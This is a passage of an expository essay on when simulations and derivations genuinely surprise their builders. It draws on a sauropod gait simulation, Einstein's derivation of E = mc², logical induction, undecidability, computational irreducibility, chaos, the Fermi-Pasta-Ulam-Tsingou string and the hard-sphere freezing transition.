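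Currie identifies two sources of such conflict. One is comparing theoretical ideas with new observations, which people often associate with experiments. The other is spelling out different parts of existing knowledge and putting them together, which people often associate with simulations. For example, a bone specialist and a muscle specialist may each have sound beliefs about an animal, but no one may have worked out what those beliefs imply together.

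### A walking dinosaur

Currie's case is a 2013 simulation by William Sellers and colleagues of *Argentinosaurus*, one of the largest of the long-necked dinosaurs called sauropods. They made a digital skeleton from a laser scan of a mounted one and gave it muscles based on those of living animals. They did not specify how it should walk. The computer tried patterns of muscle activity and searched for one that moved the animal forward using little energy.

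The simulated animal walked with its wrists locked, which the team had not expected. Its gait matched fossil trackways, the lines of footprints that sauropods left. The work also led to an unplanned conclusion about how large a walking land animal can be.

Simple geometry helps explain both results. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its proportions, its weight goes up about eight times, but the strength of its muscles, which depends on their cross-section, goes up only about four times. Very large animals are therefore weaker for their weight. A joint that stays locked needs less muscle to hold it steady than one that bends under load, so locking some joints is one way to compensate. Beyond some size, though, an animal would need a different build or a different way of moving.

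The case seems to meet both of Currie's conditions. The gait conflicted with what the team had reason to expect, and those expectations were about how heavy animals walk, not about one computer program. French and Murphy add that the result led the investigators to rethink the explanatory resources they were using for the target.

Currie strengthens Morgan's argument before using the case against her. Morgan's version depends on whether the builder can trace a result back to the model, so it is open to disputes about what counts as the given theory. Currie's version depends on what the unexpected result calls into question. An experimenter who has ruled out artefacts is left with a piece of the world that does not behave as her theory says, whereas a modeller can always blame the model. A palaeontologist who dislikes locked wrists, for example, can say that the program has the wrong muscles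 or joints and keep all her ideas about dinosaurs.

Currie answers this by appealing to validation. Once there is independent reason to think that a model behaves like its target in the relevant respects, it is no longer reasonable to blame the model for every unwelcome result. The trackways provide such a reason for the sauropod model. The palaeontologist can still reject the locked wrists, but she then has to explain how a badly wrong model produced footprints that match the trackways.

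A defender of Morgan will say that this concedes Morgan's point. If people should take the gait seriously because of the trackways, then the fossils supply the evidence, and the simulation has only suggested where to look. This objection is partly right. Without any outside evidence, the locked wrists would only be a fact about a program, and the example does not undermine Beisbart's claim that a simulation cannot refute a view of the world by itself.

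The fossils could not have given the result without the simulation either. A trackway records where the feet came down but not how the joints above them moved, and more than one way of moving the legs might leave much the same prints. The simulation connects the prints to muscles, weights and joints. The conclusion about size depends even more on the simulation, because an animal too large to have existed cannot have left footprints. The trackways support that conclusion only indirectly. They are a reason to trust the model's mechanics for an animal of one size, and the modeller has to argue that the same mechanics hold for a larger one.

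How strongly the match supports a conclusion about the wrists also depends on how the team got it. If modellers adjust a simulation until its footprints look right, the agreement is an example of what Boumans calls built-in justification, and it provides little evidence about the wrists. It provides a good deal more if the team settled on the gait before comparing the footprints.

### Three pages by Einstein

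French and Murphy extend Currie's idea from simulations to thought experiments and derivations on paper, which raise the builder's puzzle again. The philosopher Alan White wrote that nobody can be surprised by the features of what they imagine, "since one put them there". French and Murphy reply with a point from Tamar Gendler's work on Galileo's falling balls. When people imagine a scene, they draw on beliefs picked up from experience and never put into words. They put more into the scene than they are aware of, and the thought experiment can reveal what they added.

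Philosophers disagree about what a thought experiment is, and the answer affects whether one can confound people or only surprise them, in Morgan's terms. James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments give the mind direct access to laws of nature. If so, those few could confound people as a laboratory result can. John Norton thinks that all thought experiments are arguments, in which case they could only surprise people. French and Murphy conclude that Morgan's distinction is too coarse, because on either view Galileo's thought experiment forced people to reconsider a theory.

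Their example that bears most directly on Wittgenstein is Albert Einstein's 1905 derivation of E = mc². If a chain of reasoning surprises people only because it is too long to hold in mind, Einstein's three-page paper should not have surprised anybody.

In the argument, a body at rest sends out two equal pulses of light in opposite directions, with total energy E. Since the pulses balance, the body stays at rest. For an observer moving past at speed v, the pulses have a larger total energy, E/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Energy is conserved from both points of view, so the body loses more energy as measured by the moving observer than as measured at rest. Einstein defined the body's kinetic energy as its energy measured by the moving observer minus its energy measured at rest. The kinetic energy has therefore fallen by E/√(1 − v²/c²) − E, which at low speeds is very nearly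 ½(E/c²)v². Since kinetic energy at low speeds is ½mv² and the speed has not changed, the mass must have fallen by E/c².

The physicist Lise Meitner heard Einstein present the result in Salzburg in 1909. She wrote in 1964 that it had been "so overwhelmingly new and surprising" that she still remembered the lecture very well. She was writing 55 years later, but her account is better evidence of surprise than any there is for Einstein himself. Karl Popper declared that the result must have surprised Einstein, and French and Murphy can add only that Einstein's paper opens by calling its conclusion very interesting.

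Physicists already knew of a connection between mass and energy in electromagnetism, and Friedrich Hasenöhrl had derived a formula that differed from Einstein's only by a factor of 4/3, so it is not obvious what was surprising about Einstein's result. French and Murphy suggest that the surprise was that Einstein had derived his formula from general principles about space and time, which earlier researchers had not connected with the formula.

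They then apply Morgan's question to this case. The result is fully explicable within special relativity, since it follows from that theory. But the electromagnetic picture of the world that most physicists then held does not explain why mass and energy should be related through the nature of space and time. As with Galileo, the answer depends on which theory one takes as given.

The example refutes the idea that length always explains the surprise. It is a weaker objection to what Wittgenstein wrote, which was about understanding. Someone can follow three pages line by line and still not see why the conclusion holds, just as someone can check all twelve steps of the row of six and not see why it works. French and Murphy also mention that Einstein's derivation has a flaw, so a follower of Wittgenstein could say that something was still unclear in 1905. But he could not say that clearing it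 up would have left physics unchanged, since Meitner and Otto Frisch later used the formula to explain nuclear fission.

French and Murphy conclude from this history that surprise can indicate which of a theory's many consequences are worth pursuing. That is plausible, but a famous success is weak evidence for it. To know how good a guide surprise is, one would also need to count the surprising derivations that led nowhere.

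People are surprised by the consequences of what they have written down because human reasoning is limited, but that does not make the surprise only psychological. The same limits let people go years without noticing that their beliefs conflict with one another or with the consequences of their own assumptions. A result that exposes such a conflict gives them a reason to change their minds, whatever they feel about it.

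### Four questions for a reported surprise

Reports of surprising models rarely separate the feeling from the reasons behind it. Four questions help to do so:

1. Who expected what, and on what grounds? A prediction that follows from a well-supported theory counts for more than a guess, and a prediction that someone wrote down beforehand counts for more than a memory.
2. How did the builders rule out an artefact? They might have written the program again from scratch, changed the time step or the treatment of the edges, or checked the result by hand. Until they have done something of the kind, a bug is usually the likelier explanation.
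3. Did anyone explain the result from within the model, and if so, when? An explanation that arrives in an afternoon suggests that the builders had overlooked something simple. One that takes years suggests that the rules were much less transparent than they looked. If there is still no explanation, the builders may know that the model behaves in a certain way without understanding why.
4. Did the result change anyone's ideas about the target, and what evidence connected the two? For the locked wrists, the connection was a set of fossil footprints. For a result about Conway's grid, the grid itself can be the target, and a proof is enough.

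## Why a complete specification does not reveal its consequences

A builder who writes down Conway's two rules and a starting pattern has determined everything that will happen on the grid. But nobody sees all the consequences of a fact at once, as Turing pointed out in his reply to Lovelace. Logicians and mathematicians have since studied how a reasoner with this limitation should think, and why some consequences of even very simple rules are so hard to work out.

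### The scandal of deduction

Standard logics of knowledge make the assumption that Turing rejected. *Omniscience and Semantic Information* (2017) links it to axiom K, the principle that a person who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. Suppose she knows the starting pattern on the grid and also knows, for any pattern, which pattern the rules turn it into. One use of axiom K, which looks harmless, gives her the pattern at step 1. A million uses give her the pattern at step 1,000,000, without any time or effort. The logician Jaakko Hintikka treated this logical omniscience as an idealisation. He proposed two ways to avoid the problems it causes, but Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both fail.

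The idealisation seems to imply that no deduction can inform anyone. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) explains that, on the usual measure, the less probable a statement is, the more information it carries. A logical truth has probability 1, so it carries none. Every valid argument corresponds to a logical truth of the form "if these premises, then this conclusion", so it seems that a valid deduction carries no information either. In 1973 Hintikka called this a scandal of deduction and asked what point logic and mathematics would have if it were true.

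The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that a theorem adds nothing to the postulates it comes from, although it may be "psychologically new" to people who had not noticed that the postulates contained it. Wittgenstein, in his early *Tractatus*, blamed such oversights on notation. He thought that in a good enough notation, people could see what follows from what by inspection.

A truth table is a notation of this kind. It lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements in an argument, so a reader can check whether the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are true. But each extra statement doubles the number of rows, and a table for 300 statements has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. For arguments that use "all" and "some", no mechanical method can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

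Hintikka answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information is everything the premises imply, and deduction never increases it. Surface information is what a person can calculate from the premises, and it grows when an argument brings in new individuals, as when a geometer draws an extra line. D'Agostino and Floridi object that his account covers only some deductions. The account also makes every truth-table argument uninformative, even one with 300 basic statements.

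D'Agostino and Floridi suggest that a deduction tells people something new when it needs "virtual information", a temporary assumption that the premises do not contain. In a proof by cases, for example, someone who knows that A or B is true, and that each implies C, reaches C by supposing first A and then B. An argument is deeper the more of these suppositions it has to nest inside one another.

This seems a good account of why some proofs are hard to find, but it doesn't fit simulation. Nobody has to suppose anything to work out the next pattern on Conway's grid, since the state of every cell is already known, so a million steps would be as shallow as one. The person lacks the result of a very long series of easy inferences. Hempel's word "psychologically" is misleading here, because a computer has to carry out the steps too.

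### Probabilities for settled facts

People who don't know what their own assumptions imply can still assign probabilities to the possible answers. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of π as an example. The digit is already determined, and no observation of the world would help anyone find it. Before calculating it, a sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10.

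Ordinary probability theory rules this out, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

The surprisal of a result is −log₂ p, where p is the probability someone gave it beforehand. A result given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. Each digit of π has a surprisal of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for someone who gave it a probability of 1/10, and zero for a logically omniscient reasoner, who would be certain of it. Similarly, if a builder gave an empty grid only a 1% chance and the model produced one, the result has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits for that builder.

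Surprisal does not measure everything people mean by surprise. The Robinsons' lottery win has a surprisal of about 28 bits, but strangers had no reason to be amazed by it. Surprisal also depends entirely on the probability assigned beforehand, so someone with foolish expectations will accumulate many bits.

Garrabrant and colleagues use an imaginary stock market to define what makes a probability for a settled fact reasonable. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. Every day a slow process of deduction proves a few more statements. Traders buy and sell using strategies that a computer can work out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking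 only a limited loss.

"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that meets this criterion and proves that it has several other desirable properties. One concerns facts that look random. Suppose no efficient strategy can pick out which digits in an endless list of very distant digits of π are more likely to be 7s. Then the probability the inductor assigns to each new digit being a 7 approaches 10%. If it kept paying 15 cents for a share that pays $1 when the digit is a 7, a trader could sell it one share after another and make an average profit of about five cents on each.

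The inductor can also learn patterns that nobody can prove in general. If a program takes longer and longer to run on successive inputs but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually learns to predict that the output will be one of those three, long before it has time to run the program on a given input. Its predictions can get further and further ahead of deduction.

The inductor also learns to make its current probability for a statement match the probability it expects to have later. The same standard seems right for builders. A builder can expect a run to surprise her, but if she already knows which way the result will move her beliefs, she should have adjusted them before the run.

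These theorems show that there is a principled way to be uncertain about settled facts. But they describe what happens in the long run and give no useful limit on how long that is, so they don't guarantee that any particular builder's expectations are sound. An inductor that had seen only a few rows of cells on Conway's grid might be as wrong about the row of six as a person. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

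### Questions without a general method

Some questions about fully specified systems have no general method of solution. The most famous is whether a given program will eventually stop, known as the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program will stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it wouldn't. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H predicts that it won't, so H gets at least one case wrong.

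The same difficulty arises on Conway's grid, because a suitable pattern can carry out any computation that a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that deciding whether a pattern will ever die out is equivalent to the halting problem. No method can answer the question for every pattern, even for someone who knows the two rules exactly.

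The halting problem concerns what happens over unlimited time. Generation 10,000 of a finite pattern in the Game of Life is always decidable, because a computer can run the pattern that far. Undecidability also doesn't rule out shortcuts in particular cases. For example, a lone horizontal row of three live cells is horizontal at every even step, so it will be horizontal at step 10,000. *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) therefore overstates what the halting problem implies when it argues that the only way to find generation 10,000 is to go through every generation before it.

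A proof of undecidability usually covers a family of problems and may not settle any particular one. The Collatz process halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, it reaches 1 in 16 steps, and the Collatz conjecture is that it reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Conway showed in 1972 that no method can settle such questions for a generalised family of rules that includes this one. But *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that the original process is a single member of that family, so his result does not directly show that the Collatz conjecture is undecidable.

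Undecidability therefore explains few of the surprises that builders report, because they normally run a model for a limited time, and a result they have already observed is not undecidable. Undecidability matters more when they make claims beyond the run, such as that a pattern will grow forever. Even then, they can assign sensible probabilities to such claims. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, given an efficiently generated list of programs that never stop, a logical inductor comes to assign a low probability to their stopping within any time limit that a program can calculate. This holds even if nobody can prove that the programs run forever.

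### Looking for a shortcut

The more common obstacle is time. The R-pentomino is a pattern of five cells on Conway's grid, with three in a column, one to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell. It has six cells after one step, then spreads and keeps changing until step 1,103, whereas the row of five had settled by its sixth step. The settled pattern has 116 cells. Thirty of these belong to six gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, and the rest form clusters that stay still or alternate between two shapes. Anyone with a Life program can check this in seconds, but nothing about the rules or the five starting cells suggests that settling would take anywhere near 1,103 steps.

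The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with much less work than it takes to run it. A faster computer can take the same steps more quickly, but no method can skip them. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), Wolfram's principle is that most non-trivial systems are computationally irreducible.

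Irreducibility has proved difficult to define precisely. One problem, which Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, is that the fastest program for producing any one fixed result just prints it. Now that people have run the R-pentomino, a program could store its first 1,103 patterns in a table. Later patterns are easy to calculate, because the gliders keep moving in straight lines and everything else repeats. So the R-pentomino is not irreducible in any strict sense, even though the first person to study it had no better option than to run it.

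A useful definition has to cover an endless series of steps. Zwirn and Delahaye work with the elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than Conway's grid. The cells form a single row, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules from 0 to 255. Under rule 90, a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is on now. Starting from a single cell that is on, a step-by-step run needs about n² updates to reach step n, but there is a quicker way. When n is a power of two, such as 1,024, exactly two cells are on, each n places from the starting cell. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30.

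Zwirn and Delahaye call a system irreducible if every program that can find its state at any step n has to write down, in order, data from which a short calculation would recover each of the earlier states. They don't require the program to pass through exactly the same states, because a program could calculate a slightly altered version of each state and correct the last one at the end, which would still amount to running the system step by step. They then prove what Wolfram had assumed, that no program can find the states of such a system essentially faster than an efficient step-by-step run.

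Zwirn and Delahaye leave open the problem of proving that any particular system meets the definition of computational irreducibility. Rules 30 and 110 are only candidates, along with familiar tasks such as finding the nth prime number. Israeli and Goldenfeld disagree. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they call rule 110 proven irreducible on the grounds that it can imitate any computer. I think Zwirn and Delahaye are right to be more cautious. The ability to imitate any computer makes some questions about a system's unlimited future undecidable, but it doesn't by itself rule out a faster way to compute step n. In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that Wolfram's definition is loose and use undecidability instead.

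A looser definition can also count too many systems as irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) requires only that, for almost all starting states, predicting t steps takes time at least proportional to t. Rule 90 seems to meet this definition despite its shortcuts, because its rows grow by two cells a step and just writing out row t takes time proportional to t. The paper's claim that living systems with several interacting "organic codes" must be irreducible therefore implies less about prediction than it appears to.

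The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in his account of emergence, the appearance of large-scale features that a system's parts lack. *Duality, Fundamentality, and Emergence* (2018) reports his 1997 proposal that a feature is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules, but only by simulation. The settled pattern of the R-pentomino looks like an example. Weak emergence need not be mysterious, since the rules still determine the result.

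Bedau's proposal is attractive because it doesn't define emergence by how anyone feels. *Duality, Fundamentality, and Emergence* agrees with him that weak emergence is not merely subjective, since it comes from the complexity of the theoretical description. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) quotes a bolder claim, that even a "Laplacian supercalculator", an imaginary being who calculates much faster than people, "would still need to simulate." The paper replies that this depends on which formal theories she may use. That seems right, because "only by simulation" is a claim about every possible method, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists.

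*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) draws a more modest link between surprise and the length of the instructions needed to get from the small-scale description to the large-scale one. People tend to find the result unsurprising when short instructions are enough, as with an average over many particles, and are more likely to find it unexpected when no short instructions will do. This is a matter of degree, which fits builders' experience better than a sharp line between systems with shortcuts and systems without them.

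### Tiny differences in the starting values

In the examples so far, each cell is either on or off, so the starting pattern can be specified exactly. Models in physics usually start from measured quantities, and a small measurement error can grow until it ruins the prediction. Edward Lorenz encountered this problem in a weather simulation, but it also arises in a single line of arithmetic that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x).

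Starting from 0.2, the first four results are 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890 and 0.8219. Starting from 0.201, they are 0.6424, 0.9189, 0.2981 and 0.8370. The gap between the two series grows from 0.001 to about 0.015 in four steps.

The rate follows from substituting sin²θ for x, which turns 4x(1 − x) into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, or sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle θ and any error in it. The error in x grows unevenly, but on average it doubles too. Thirty-three doublings multiply an error by about 8.6 billion, so two runs whose starting values differ by 10⁻¹⁰ will be unrelated after about 33 steps.

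The same calculation shows that this sensitivity differs from irreducibility. The formula sin²(2ⁿθ) gives the value after n steps without computing the earlier steps. But it does not help someone who has measured θ with a small error, because it multiplies that error by 2ⁿ.

The builder of a fully specified model chose the starting value and knows it exactly, so in principle she can avoid the problem. But the number of decimal places in the exact result doubles with every step. Starting from 0.2, the result has eight decimal places after three steps and more than eight billion after 33, so a computer has to round it. Ordinary programs keep about sixteen digits, and after fifty-odd steps the rounding errors have grown so large that the computed result no longer approximates the exact one.

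The rounded calculation is also fully specified, but it is a different model from the exact rule. If two machines round differently, their results from the same starting value will eventually be completely different, even though neither has made an error. A builder who finds something striking at step 100 therefore has to check whether it comes from the rule or from the rounding. A simple test is to change the number of digits and see whether the feature disappears, which would mean it was an artefact of the rounding.

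Some features of the process usually remain predictable. For almost every starting value, the exact process spends half its time above 0.5 and about a fifth of its time below 0.1. Someone who cannot predict the number at step 100 can still predict how often numbers in a given range will occur in the long run.

### Asking for less detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested systematically whether giving up some detail makes cellular automata easier to predict. Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row of cells into equal blocks and replaces each block with a single cell that keeps only part of the information. They then looked for a new rule that describes how the blocks change. They accepted a rule only if summarising the starting row and then running the new rule always gave the same result as running the original rule and then summarising.

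Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. The resulting patterns look random. But if we group the cells in threes and count a group as on only when all three of its cells are on, the groups follow rule 128, under which a group stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. Each step for the groups covers three steps for the cells.

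Under cellular automaton rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be on only if those three and the cells on either side were all on at the previous step. Solid stretches of on cells therefore lose one cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more can form. A stretch of 21 cells will shrink to three after nine steps, regardless of the rest of the row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but the new rule is sometimes about as complex as the old one, so a rule that can be coarse-grained isn't necessarily easy to predict. Some of the simplifications are also trivial. For rule 110, one of them amounts to the fact that the sequence off, on, off, on, off can occur only in the starting row. This is a correct prediction about a system whose details seem to resist shortcuts, but it is of little interest.

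Israeli and Goldenfeld could not find a coarse description for sixteen cellular automaton rules. Twelve of these were rules 30, 45 and 106 and their equivalents, including mirror images. They could not tell whether they had failed because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason. In their longer paper, they argue that almost all cellular automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. However, a builder may not care about the behavior that can still be described at that scale.

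*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and calls the message of irreducibility misleading. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the gas as a whole obeys a simple law connecting pressure, volume and temperature. This is a good reason not to give up on a system just because its details are complicated. But the gas law doesn't make it any easier to predict where a particular molecule will be.

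*A topological approach to the problem of emergence in complex systems* (2016) notes that Bedau thought simulations of systems without shortcuts might still reveal regularities that people could state as compact laws. People may need a long run to discover such a law, but they may then be able to use it without running the simulation again.

Whether a surprise is reasonable also depends on the level of detail being predicted. A builder could not reasonably be expected to foresee every cell in a long run of rule 146. If she had studied the rule closely, though, she would have less reason to be surprised that the solid stretches kept shrinking, because the proof takes a few lines. Similarly, engineers may be able to forecast a network's average error during training without knowing what the finished network will be able to do.

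### How far the mathematics goes

The mathematics strongly supports the claim that builders can reasonably be ignorant of what their specification implies. This can happen whenever the calculation is long and they know of no quicker method, even if the problem is decidable and no one has proved that shortcuts are impossible. Logical induction also shows that uncertainty about the answer can be principled.

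A builder's ignorance may also be reasonable when her particular expectation is not. It was reasonable to have no idea how long the R-pentomino would last, but anyone certain that it would die within ten steps needed a reason to think so. No theorem about irreducibility can justify that certainty afterward.

These results also cannot show that a surprising output is informative about the world. They concern the relation between rules and their consequences, and the rules may describe nothing outside the computer. A distant digit of π, for example, has 3.3 bits of surprisal whether or not anyone has a use for it.

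## Surprises reported from simulations in physics

A physicist can reasonably not know what her own equations imply, but whether this has mattered to physics is a historical question. Several physicists left fairly detailed accounts of simulation runs that startled them or their colleagues. These accounts often show what people expected, how they ruled out an artefact, how long it took to explain the result, and whether anyone changed their mind about the system being simulated.

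### A string that went back to its first shape

In 1953 physicists at Los Alamos began using the MANIAC, an early electronic computer, to study a vibrating string. *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I* (Fermi, Pasta and Ulam, 1955) describes the results. Enrico Fermi died before the report was finished. Its title page lists Mary Tsingou, who programmed the machine and ran the computations, among those who did the work but not among those who wrote the report. Many physicists now include her name in the name of the problem.

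Their string was a row of up to 64 point masses, with springs between neighbours and both ends fixed. If every spring pulls back exactly in proportion to its extension, the motion is a sum of simple patterns called modes. Mode 1 is a single arch, mode 2 has two halves that move in opposite directions, mode 3 has three parts, and so on. These modes do not exchange energy, so a string that starts as a single arch always keeps that pattern.

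The group added a small extra force that breaks the proportion. In one version, a mass with displacement xᵢ has the acceleration

(xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

where α sets the strength of the extra force. They kept that force to about a tenth of the ordinary one at the largest displacements.

The squared terms let energy pass between modes. In mode 1, the extension of the springs follows a cosine curve along the string. Squaring that curve produces one with half the wavelength, because cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), so the extra force drives mode 2. Modes 1 and 2 together then drive mode 3, and so on.

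The stated aim was to measure how quickly the string approached equipartition, in which every mode has the same average energy. This suggests that the model's builders expected equipartition to occur, and they had good reason to. Of all the ways to divide a fixed amount of energy among 32 modes, very few leave almost all of it in three or four. A system that moves evenly through its possible states would therefore spend nearly all its time close to an equal division. Fermi had argued in 1923 that mechanical systems generally move through their states in this way.

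In the first run that the report plots, 32 masses started as a single arch, with α = ¼. Energy began to move into the higher modes, as expected, but then stopped spreading. Mode 2 grew until it had more energy than all the others together, mode 3 later took its place, and the modes above the fifth never held much. The run lasted about 30,000 steps, or roughly 165 swings of the string, and towards the end mode 1 returned to within one per cent of its initial energy. Fermi and colleagues wrote that such features were, from the beginning, "surprising to us".

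They checked the arithmetic by confirming that the total energy stayed constant, as it should, and by running some cases without the extra force, where they knew the right answer. In those cases the machine was correct to about one per cent even after 10,000 steps. The same behaviour appeared with two other kinds of extra force and with several starting shapes, so an error in one formula is an unlikely cause. In 1972 Tsingou and James Tuck published much longer runs, in which the returns became less exact for a while and then improved again.

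The 1955 report offers no real explanation. It compares the string to a compound pendulum, whose two parts pass energy back and forth, and remarks that nobody would expect this of a system with sixteen or more parts. Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal supplied the missing idea in 1965. If the masses are very close together and the waves are long, the chain behaves like a continuous medium. Zeleny (2012), in *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam Experiment*, gives the equation for this limit as the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which had been known since 1895 as a description of waves in shallow water:

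∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + δ² ∂³u/∂x³ = 0

The second term makes the higher parts of a wave travel faster, so its front steepens. The third term spreads out short ripples and stops the front from becoming vertical.

Zabusky and Kruskal also solved this equation on a computer, starting with one smooth wave on a closed loop. The front steepened and broke up into a train of pulses, each moving at a steady speed that depended on its height. When a tall pulse caught up with a short one, both kept their shapes after colliding. Zabusky and Kruskal called these pulses solitons. After about thirty times as long as the first steepening had taken, the solitons nearly lined up again and the original wave reappeared. The string's energy had not spread because a few durable pulses carried it.

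Whether the string confounded its builders during those ten years, in Morgan's sense, depends partly on what counts as the given theory. If the theory includes everything the equations imply, the result only surprised them. But the result conflicted with what they believed about systems of many parts, and nothing else they believed could account for it. Tsingou could in principle have traced every addition that the MANIAC made, and the trace would have confirmed that the energy came back without showing why. Physicists needed a new concept rather than more facts about the world, and once they had it they could explain the result from the equations alone. They also varied the design to see whether the behaviour survived, as Morgan's experimental economists do with an odd result.

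Currie's two conditions fit this case more easily. Physicists expected equipartition in every nearly linear system with many parts, including the vibrating atoms of a crystal, so the result gave them reason to rethink a good deal.

The simulated string also needed little validation, because the target was mostly the equations themselves and no one had to find a real string with the same springs. But the run showed how the equations behave only over the time it covered. In 1966 Felix Izrailev and Boris Chirikov argued that energy does spread through such a chain when the extra force is strong enough, and later work suggests that it eventually spreads even in weakly disturbed chains, over far longer times. The run therefore refuted the belief that a small disturbance quickly leads to energy being shared equally, but did not rule out that this happens eventually.

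### Do hard spheres freeze?

Fermi's group seem to have agreed on what would happen. In the case of hard spheres, physicists disagreed beforehand, and someone counted their votes.

The model is a box of identical balls that bounce off one another and exert no other force. At low density they move like a gas. The dispute was over whether compressing them would make them freeze into a crystal well before they were packed as tightly as possible. Many people think molecules freeze because attraction pulls them into place, and these balls do not attract one another.

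*Colloidal Hard Spheres* (2023) traces the idea that hard spheres would freeze to a speculation by the chemist John Kirkwood in 1939. They freeze because order can leave each sphere more room to move. Spheres in a random heap jam when they fill about 64 per cent of the space, while a regular stack can fill 74 per cent. At 60 per cent, spheres in a disordered arrangement can hardly move, but those in a regular one can still rattle around their places. The spheres therefore have more possible arrangements when they are ordered, and in that sense the crystal has the higher entropy.

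Mayer sketches the argument against a transition in *The Varenna Conference on Simple Liquids*, a report on a meeting of September 1957. According to this argument, expanding a tightly packed crystal of very many balls by even a negligible amount lets whole layers slide over one another without requiring energy, and long-range order disappears. The crystal can therefore exist only at the tightest packing, so a transition at any larger volume "just isn't there!" Kirkwood had derived a transition from his equations, but sceptics could discount this because he had relied on an unproved assumption.

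Hoover and Hoover's *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps* (2020) reports that at a January 1957 meeting at the Stevens Institute in New Jersey, the physicist George Uhlenbeck asked for a show of hands on whether hard spheres had a transition. According to the record of the meeting, he announced the result as "Even, again!", because a vote in Seattle the previous autumn had also been a tie. *A Life in Statistical Mechanics* (2017), Joel Lebowitz's recollections, instead places an evenly split vote in Seattle in 1957, and *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) adds that several Nobel laureates took part. Hoover and Hoover's dates deserve more weight because their account relies on a written record. All three accounts agree that the vote was even.

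Someone who took the tied vote to mean a probability of one half would have had a surprisal of one bit when the spheres froze, the same as for a coin toss. But individual voters may have been quite sure of their answers. A sceptic who gave freezing a one in ten chance would have had a surprisal of 3.3 bits. We can't tell from the vote how confident anyone was, or who voted which way. Some voters may also have heard early news of the calculations.

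Alder and Wainwright reported the decisive runs in August 1957, in *Phase Transition for a Hard Sphere System*. They used molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of every particle. Hard spheres move in straight lines between collisions, so the program only has to find the next collision, work out the new velocities and repeat. Most runs had 32 spheres, which started in a regular lattice. A sphere that left the box on one side re-entered on the other.

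At intermediate densities the pressure stayed at a lower level for a long time and then suddenly jumped to a higher one, rather than settling at one value. At the lower level each sphere remained trapped between its neighbours, as in a crystal, while at the higher level the spheres changed places, as in a fluid. The first jump came after only 400 collisions when the volume was 1.54 times that of the tightest packing, but after 95,000 when it was 1.525 times. The IBM 704 could calculate about 7,000 collisions an hour, so the longer wait took nearly fourteen hours. It would have taken thirteen days on the older UNIVAC, which could calculate 300 an hour.

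Alder and Wainwright wrote that their results "strongly indicated" a transition. They had calculated the pressure in two ways, and simulations with 108 spheres gave the same two pressure levels as those with 32. At Los Alamos, William Wood and Jack Jacobson obtained matching pressures by a Monte Carlo method, which moves the spheres at random instead of following their collisions. For a bug to explain the result, two quite different programs would have had to produce the same false answer.

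The result did not surprise Alder, who had been Kirkwood's student. As Michael records in *An Interview with Bernie Alder*, he said in 1997 that they had predicted the transition, though on shaky ground. He was puzzled that an earlier Monte Carlo study at Los Alamos had not found it. *From fifty years ago, the birth of modern liquid-state science* (2016) reports that Kirkwood and others wondered for a while whether the Monte Carlo method was flawed. Those who believed in the transition saw the earlier negative result as the anomaly and suspected an artefact. A builder's suspicion depends on what she expected, so she may suspect an error even in a result that shows nothing unusual.

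In a run of 50,000 collisions, the spheres stayed trapped by their neighbours at a volume 50 per cent above the tightest packing, although the sceptics' argument against freezing implied that order should vanish after the slightest expansion. A sceptic could still object that the argument was about a very large number of spheres, and that 32 in a repeating box might be unable to slide past one another. Mayer accepted the transition, but said the surprising thing was that the denser phase "can hardly retain much long-range order" and must resemble a liquid. His surprise included a misreading of the result, since the denser phase is a crystal.

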